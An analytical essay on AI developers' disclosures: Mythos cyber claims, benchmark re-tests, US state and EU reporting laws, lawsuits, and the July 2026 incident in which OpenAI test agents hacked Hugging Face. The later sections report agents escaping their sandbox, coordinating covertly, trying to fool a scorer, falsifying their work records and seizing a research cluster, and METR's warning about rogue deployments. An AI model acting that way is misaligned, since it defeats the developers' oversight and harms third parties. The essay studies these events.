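### Whether Anthropic overstated Mythos's hacking ability

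In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the model had found thousands of flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and browser. The company called this a leap in finding and exploiting flaws, and limited access to selected organisations. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported a more measured reaction among security specialists. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside testing suggested a specialised version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as powerful.

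Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most thorough review of the public evidence. It separates the two abilities in Anthropic's claim. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5 months).

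People disagreed partly because they were referring to different versions of Mythos. Some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5, since both scored near the maximum.

The two ranges overlap, so the exact size of Mythos's lead is uncertain. Epoch AI also took some of its scores from developers' own reports, including one for an Anthropic test that contributed substantially to the result. But the UK government's AI Security Institute independently reached a similar view. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts at one simulation that no earlier model had completed.

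The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, including partners that had used Mythos, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised.

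The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly run several other AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at this than earlier tools. However, curl is only one project and is unusually hard to improve. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantages in this area are that it raises fewer false alarms overall and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves people a lot of checking.

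The claim held up for exploiting flaws, but the leap in capability at finding them may have been overstated. If so, the danger was overstated too, which is unusual among the documented cases. The fears that Insurance Journal described are a separate matter, because governments could have overreacted even if Anthropic had reported every figure correctly.

### What re-tests miss

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had scores from only one party. They found 181 sets of comparable results from more than one organisation, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of those sets. They don't report whether developers' scores tended to be higher, and different settings or ordinary noise could explain much of the disagreement.

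Outsiders often cannot repeat a test, because about 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting they would need, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied about 17% of these settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

Where re-tests show that published scores were too high or too low, the errors fit the developers' incentives fairly well. The advertised scores for o3 in mathematics and for Llama 4 as a chatbot were higher than the released products achieved, while OpenAI's virology scores for o3 showed no progress in a dangerous ability that had in fact improved. However, each gap has a plausible innocent explanation, and journalists and researchers picked these cases because they looked odd.

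Outsiders are more likely to discover that a developer has overstated a model's skill than that it has understated the model's danger, even if developers do both equally often. Anyone who has the test problems can check a claim about mathematics as soon as the model goes on sale, but outsiders can't repeat a private test like Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons. A public model's safeguards may also block the answers they would need to score.

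## What developers must tell regulators, and the complaints so far

Outsiders can't repeat a developer's private tests, so lawmakers have begun to require developers to report on them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules in August. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, along with parts of a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Under all four laws, developers mostly describe their own tests. Only the Illinois law requires an outside audit, and only the EU's lets officials test a model themselves.

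### Duties in three American states

All three states regulate companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to *large* developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card.

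These laws define *catastrophic risk* narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes job losses and cases where a chatbot harms one user.

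The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy much of California's wording but set shorter deadlines and higher fines for repeat violations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
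| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
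| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The deadlines probably matter less than the definition of a *critical safety incident*. An event counts if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if someone dies or is injured because the developer lost control of a model or an intruder gained access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it works). It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another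 company but physically hurt nobody, as in the Hugging Face incident, wouldn't automatically qualify. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. California must report anonymised totals every year from 2027, but a total of zero wouldn't rule out many less serious incidents in a developer's own logs.

Developers don't have to publish a report on models that only their own staff use, because the laws define deployment as making a model available to someone else. Instead, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but New York and Illinois must agree to the change. An earlier version of SB 53 would have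 made these assessments public, according to the Assembly's analysis. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, but it prevents staff and outside researchers from comparing the summaries with what they know.

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Investigators should therefore have the original to compare with the public version if a dispute arises.

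The Illinois audit resembles the Gujarat reform in some respects. The developer can't make payment depend on the auditor's findings, neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. But the developer still chooses the auditor and pays it directly, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's checks, so a reputation for leniency could help an auditor win work. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could reasonably ask to see the records behind a number in a system card.

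New York is expanding its ability to check what developers report. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review safety frameworks.

### What counts as false or misleading

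The three states' laws use almost identical words. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could cover an interview or a blog post.

The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed a wrong figure could still break the law if it had no reasonable basis for that belief. The exemption wasn't in the original California bill. It will probably decide many cases, because honest experts disagree about what test results mean.

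The ban most clearly covers a material figure that the developer's own records contradict. Omitting a bad result, or reporting only the most flattering of several scores, could also make a statement misleading. The ban is much harder to apply to weak testing, because the developer reports a real score and can say it believed the conclusion. The laws also leave the choice of tests largely to the developer, because it has to summarise the assessments that its own framework calls for. Claims about how much research AI does are covered only if they bear on catastrophic risk. A pledge like OpenAI's, to devote 20% of its computing power to controlling AI that might be dangerous, would have a good chance of being covered, but OpenAI made it long before SB 53 existed.

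A LessWrong comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible for voluntary remarks, since companies aren't penalized for silence. It is less of a worry for the risk summaries, which large developers must publish. But the same incentive could lead developers to make vaguer promises in their frameworks, because those are harder to break.

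### The European Union and the White House Accord

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Those with the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm.

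Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models in use.

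A request to a model developer must include a warning of possible fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Because the warning covers incomplete answers, these requests could work better against omissions than the American bans, which apply to what a developer states. If the answers are inadequate, the office can run its own evaluation of the model, which could also expose weak testing.

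The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had reportedly judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. That would mean the office wanted more information, not that it had found either company hid something. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act applies in these cases.

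The United States has no comparable federal law. The White House Accord, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. How much these audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can see and publish. A company that broke the accord would mainly risk embarrassment, though it could be liable under other laws if it had told customers or investors it was complying.

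### Protection for staff who report a problem

California and Illinois forbid developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The laws protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with directors and senior executives every quarter, except that a report doesn't go to anyone it accuses. A system like this could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, when directors relied heavily on Sam Altman for information about safety reviews.

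California's law gives employees fairly strong protection once a case reaches court. If an employee shows that reporting a problem probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Illinois section has no such rule.

In California, the employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, though evaluators may be best able to understand the information. Legislators also dropped contractors from the California bill. Employees outside safety roles have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws, as do employees in New York, whose RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

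The EU offers a wider route for reporting. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and others who work with a model developer can write to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. This could greatly help officials check figures, since they often need to ask the person who sent a tip which log to request.

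### How much a fine costs

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day, so California's maximum fine of $1 million equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 23 minutes. Fines of $1 million for each of 100 violations would equal 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue. For a developer that just reaches the $500 million threshold, one $1 million fine equals about 17 hours of revenue.

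California and New York had considered much larger fines. California's bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million. New York reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even those fines would have been small for the biggest companies.

The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue (about 11 days' worth), whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% would be about $2 billion.

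Under the earlier condition for deterrence, a $1 million fine alone can't deter a developer from giving a false figure if it gains more than $1 million by doing so and keeps the gain, even if detection is certain. However, most of a developer's potential losses come from other consequences. An investigation could force it to hand over internal records, which might then support other lawsuits. Customers and staff could leave, and a planned release or share sale could be delayed. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that the bigger risk in Europe is an order to stop using a system until the company proves that it complies. These losses depend on somebody discovering the problem, and a small state office with confidential summaries may not discover much.

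### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports both sides.

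The framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. In the Midas Project's interpretation, the "high" rating alone triggered this requirement, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI says the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It accepts that the framework's wording was ambiguous and says it clarified the meaning in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. It also says that the model didn't show such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, confirmed this.

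The Midas Project replies that OpenAI can't be sure the model lacks that autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks without help. OpenAI acknowledges it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect measures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode sponsored SB 53, so it has an interest in a strict reading.

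Whether OpenAI violated SB 53 depends first on what its framework meant at the time of release. If the framework had always required both conditions, the next question is whether OpenAI's tests for autonomy were good enough. If the system card changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI may have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Good faith would help OpenAI against a charge of misleading people, particularly because it explained its reading in the system card. But SB 53 has no good-faith exemption for failing to follow a framework.

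The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project's claim therefore remains an outside group's allegation, and OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. Nobody has accused OpenAI of inventing a score. The dispute still shows how much a developer gains from writing its own rules, since the same test results can satisfy one reading of a rule and violate another.

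### Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous. It also alleges that the chatbot has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it. The state is asking the court to stop the alleged deception and hold Altman liable for harm.

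The suit concerns consumer marketing more than catastrophic risk, so it covers misleading claims that SB 53 doesn't. It accuses OpenAI of overstating both safety and capability. For example, it quotes advertisements that promote ChatGPT for running a farm or managing health care, and alleges that the ads don't disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It also quotes OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent outperformed humans on realistic data science tasks.

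Florida argues that ChatGPT is unreliable, citing a study in which AI chatbots misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. That figure covers several companies' products and a different kind of task, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's score in data science. The complaint's claim that Altman has a pattern of deception draws on the New Yorker's investigation, so it doesn't independently confirm what the magazine's sources said.

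Florida says it knows OpenAI's public statements directly. It makes its other allegations, including those about what OpenAI knew about dangers and when, "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things a party believes but hasn't yet proved. Dated internal warnings would be much stronger evidence than the advertisements. If the case goes far enough, Florida could ask the court to make OpenAI produce them.

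OpenAI has generally answered earlier accusations from lawmakers and rivals by saying that it takes safety seriously. A court would have to examine this suit's claims one by one. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to provide similar information without accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered makers of companion chatbots to explain what they had told users and parents about their products' negative effects.

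### Investors as a second audience

A developer that sells shares to the public must make statements that investors can sue over. Pao, Brien and Quinn, three partners at the law firm Cooley, warn companies in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that courts may compare these statements with their reports to AI regulators.

The main example is Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and didn't mention the dragging. Federal and state rules required it to report what had happened, but the public got the full account only after California suspended the company's permit. Investors sued that December.

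In March 2025 a federal court let important parts of the investors' case proceed. It compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and held that the differences were enough to support a claim that the statements were false and that the company had the state of mind required for fraud. The court ruled on whether the investors had alleged enough and did not find that Cruise had defrauded them.

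The court also let investors sue over Cruise's description of its cars as having "Level 4 autonomy", because an industry standard defines that term. It didn't let them sue over "fully driverless", which they would have understood to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. A developer's statement that it has or hasn't crossed a threshold in its safety framework is more like "Level 4", since the framework defines the threshold.

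Anthropic's statements about AI-driven research are good candidates for this check. Its August statement to the public was cautious and its November statement to investors was more dramatic, but both could be accurate because they came months apart. A confidential risk summary from the same weeks as the investor filing would be a better comparison. If Anthropic described the threshold for dramatic acceleration as distant in that summary, it would have to explain why it had told investors that it might soon reach it.

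Outsiders can't make that comparison because the states exempt the summaries from public-records laws. State officials can, and a court might order a company to produce its copies during a lawsuit. A new Connecticut law will create another useful record by requiring large developers to give their directors quarterly reports on anonymised internal warnings about catastrophic risk.

Securities law works best on figures that affect the share price. Investors may care a lot about a capability score and hardly at all about the share of computing power used for safety, so a developer could misstate that share with little risk of a shareholder suit. Liability can also make companies less informative. Pao and colleagues advise them to check their statements for words like "all" and "fully", and to prefer plain language that a court is less likely to test against a technical definition. The advice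 is sensible, but a company that follows it will give investors fewer claims that anyone can check. Cheap-talk theory also predicts that speakers will be vaguer when they and their audience want different things.

### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

The Midas Project and Florida both accuse OpenAI of making its products seem safer than they are. Critics also accuse developers of exaggerating danger to influence the rules. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that advanced models were dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing before release. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, examined what the two companies could gain.

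Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in how governments control their technology. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and midterm elections were approaching. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and called for a pause, the companies used the attention to promote their safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering.

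Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of threats to human existence draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. This could be true even if every warning were accurate, so the distortion would be closer to omission than to a false statement.

Anthropic answered that it has been calling for regulation for several years. This makes it less likely that the company invented its concerns for the share sale, though it has had commercial reasons to shape the rules for much of that time. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause sets back a company's work, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but a company might also stop training to fix a technical fault. OpenAI's records should show why it stopped and whether the computing power went to another model.

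The state laws passed so far give little support to the theory that large developers want to burden smaller rivals. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York will charge those companies for the cost of running its system. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, although it is one of the companies subject to the law's strictest duties. But the duties are light and the fines tiny, so supporting the law was an easy way to look responsible. A requirement for independent testing before every release could favour large companies much more, especially if it applied to developers of all sizes.

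A warning alone is weak evidence of a developer's motive, because both sincere developers and those that only want an advantage would issue one. Support for a costly rule is stronger evidence. Suppose 60% of sincere developers and 15% of purely strategic ones would support such a rule. An observer who began with even odds should then be 80% confident that a supporter is sincere (0.60 / 0.75). These percentages are invented, and many developers are probably both sincere and strategic.

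Private records would help more than public behaviour in judging whether a developer's warnings are sincere. If its internal forecasts and messages to its board were as alarming as its speeches, the warning was probably sincere, even if it later proved wrong. It would be strong evidence of exaggeration if executives told their board that a danger was remote while telling Congress that it was close. Records of what the developer's lobbyists asked for in private would also help, since a company that believed its own warnings would have little reason to oppose audits of the dangers it described.

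Investor filings are less useful for this purpose than they seem. Warning shareholders about a danger makes a company harder to sue over it, so its lawyers have a reason to list even unlikely risks. An alarming sentence in a filing may reflect legal caution rather than a forecast.

The state bans on misleading statements could also apply to exaggeration, because they cover false statements that either overstate or understate catastrophic risk. But the good-faith exemption would protect most warnings, and an attorney general would probably rather pursue a company that hid a danger than one that exaggerated it. Enforcement is therefore likely to deter understatement more than overstatement, which gives developers another reason to err on the side of alarm when they are unsure.

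## What outside investigators found inside developers

A court can make a developer hand over its records, but that often takes years. With the company's consent, outside investigators have sometimes gained access within weeks. The most revealing case followed a July 2026 attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI gave a first account that month and a longer one on August 26, the same day outside researchers published theirs.

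### Three accounts of one attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret code as proof. Each agent was one running copy of a model, working on one task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each supposed to work alone and without open internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages in a shared system for installing software, then got onto the internet, and finally got into Hugging Face's servers.

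OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on July 21 and updated it on July 28 and 29. Its August account consists of a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

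| | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, August | METR and Redwood Research, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | "A combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one | Two models, mainly the unreleased one | About 700 agents, nearly all of them copies of the unreleased model |
| Motive | To get the test's solutions | To pass the test, though many agents already had the right code | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
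| Cooperation between agents | Not mentioned | An improvised message board, first used in May | About 1,200 agents, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Earliest event described | The test itself | May 8 | June 26 |

The accounts differ most on motive. In July OpenAI wrote that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which makes the attack sound like cheating that escalated. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes within hours of finding each other. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they spent days trying to deceive this scorer. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records METR reviewed contained small, successful tests of a way to falsify those records. An agent that tampers with evidence of its conduct is more worrying than one that looks up answers, because developers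 rely on that evidence to supervise it.

### Did OpenAI understate the scale?

According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, the incident was much larger than people had believed, with about 700 agents "instead of one or two". The comparison confuses the number of models with the number of agents. OpenAI's two models ran as hundreds of agents, and the July statement named the two models but gave no number of agents.

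It was easy to confuse the number of models involved with the number of copies. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) referred to a single model. The Indian Express, carrying a New York Times article, wrote that "two of its most powerful artificial intelligence systems" had gone rogue, then called them "agents" in the next paragraph. OpenAI could have prevented this confusion with one sentence explaining that many copies had taken part.

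Whether omitting that sentence was a distortion depends on what OpenAI's records supported on July 21. The company had copied the message board the day before, so it had much of the data needed for a count. But it had connected its agents to the attack only that same day, and it described its findings as preliminary. METR's researchers had records from about 285 agents until mid-August, when OpenAI gave them a much fuller set. OpenAI had also called the incident "unprecedented", and its staff described how the agents had cooperated at a security conference on August 5. This is weak evidence of deliberate understatement, and the press claim is wrong about what OpenAI had said.

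*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) describes how Hugging Face also revised its early account, correcting the length of the attack and softening its claim that the agents were after an answer key. Such revisions are normal in the first weeks of an investigation, and a developer that waited until every number was final would leave other companies exposed.

How large the incident seems still depends on the unit counted. It involved two models, 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents ran code, about 700 attackers, and about 17,600 recovered actions by Dubach's count. These figures are consistent with each other, but the share of agents that misbehaved would be more useful. METR could write only that OpenAI had launched "at least tens of thousands" of agents, and OpenAI redacted some quantitative details of these runs. The share that joined the message board would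 be 6% if there were 20,000 agents, but only 1.3% if there were 90,000.

### What took longer to come out

The July statement is more open to criticism for what it left out about earlier warnings. OpenAI disclosed in August that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI added that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software-installing system to exchange messages and reach further into the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

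A week later the agents' activity crashed that system, and responders found that somebody had taken control of it. They closed the holes they knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7. By the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages and were back on the internet.

OpenAI mentioned none of this on July 21. It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it, but a reader of OpenAI's account could easily have concluded that the company caught its agents quickly.

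This is the best candidate for an omission in the July account, because OpenAI's files already contained the June and early July findings. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A company that suspected its own agents would be unlikely to do that. A company can therefore give an incomplete account without anyone deciding to hide anything, because the people who write it haven't seen all the findings.

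OpenAI also filled most of this gap itself within five weeks, and conceded that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. The outside investigators couldn't have filled it, because the events of May were outside their agreed scope. They provided the number of agents, the motive and the attempts to falsify records, while the most embarrassing dates came from OpenAI. Forlini lists some things that OpenAI still hadn't published, including its exact instructions to the agents, which METR only summarised. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw, so they knew they were breaking the rules of the test.

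### Which authorities heard

OpenAI reported the first software flaw to its maker, JFrog, on July 6. It told Hugging Face about its agents' role on July 20 and the public on July 21. None of the 16 timeline entries in its August summary records a report to a regulator. OpenAI had reportedly volunteered some documents to the EU's AI Office before the office's formal request in late August, but the date of that first contact isn't public.

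Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told the New York Times that he couldn't be sure the incident was unprecedented, because reporting such events is still voluntary. It is voluntary under federal law, but California has a reporting rule. That rule may not cover this attack, so the lack of a public record doesn't show that OpenAI broke the rule.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in mid-November. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". On July 28, OpenAI had said that its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large. Both statements could be true if the other 79 incidents were smaller, or if OpenAI found them later. The figure of 80 is an allegation and depends on how the state defines an incident. If the case goes ahead,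 the court may see the logs needed to settle the matter.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI invited the investigators for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for a total of six days on site. They could study the agents' records only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from the last week of it. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question could help to excuse the company, but it was also reasonable, and the investigators found that impossible tasks had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

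METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, so the investigators paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from what the text points out. This helps a great deal, because readers can't see what was removed but know that three people who did see it thought the conclusions could stand without it.

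METR's investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. METR had a reason to be lenient because it needed the company's permission to return, just as the auditors in Gujarat had a reason because they wanted repeat business.

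The repeat visits show how much access can change a finding. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so records by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit, it ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and added 1,196 records, some of which overlapped with the first set. Cotra told the New York Times that the team's view had changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that it learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. If OpenAI hadn't asked the team back, the public would have received a confident report based on a narrow sample.

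The investigators also tested whether the fuller set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many records were missing. The same check would work on an incident log. In this case, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the records, so the check could catch accidental gaps more reliably than deliberate ones.

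### What the investigators couldn't establish

Many of the agents' records ran to millions of words, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading. These reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. When an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description, the AI reviewer didn't flag this as deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", and Greenblatt joked about a "slop-vestigation". The team saw no sign that the reviewers had lied to it, but wasn't confident it would have noticed if they had.

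The records may also be unreliable. By July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over a system that stored their messages, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed much, but couldn't rule it out. They couldn't question the unreleased model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. For several facts they had to rely on OpenAI's statements alone, including the claim that nothing critical had happened between June 26 and July 6.

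Other matters were out of scope from the start: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the agents got into OpenAI's own systems. The last may be the most serious, because agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters between July 13 and 19. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts".

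OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication of their report, and set an important precedent for the industry. METR largely agreed. It praised the company for answering questions freely and sharing more data than it had first offered, at a time when its staff were very busy. No law had required OpenAI to let anyone in. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wasn't persuaded that trade secrets justify such tight limits. She pointed out that makers of aircraft and nuclear equipment have secrets too, and outsiders still get access to their systems.

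### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had tried a broader approach in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, about the danger that AI developers' own agents could start working against them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used and monitored those models.

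METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It didn't think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible in the coming months. Two months later, the agents on OpenAI's message board went unnoticed for days, though OpenAI stopped them once it looked.

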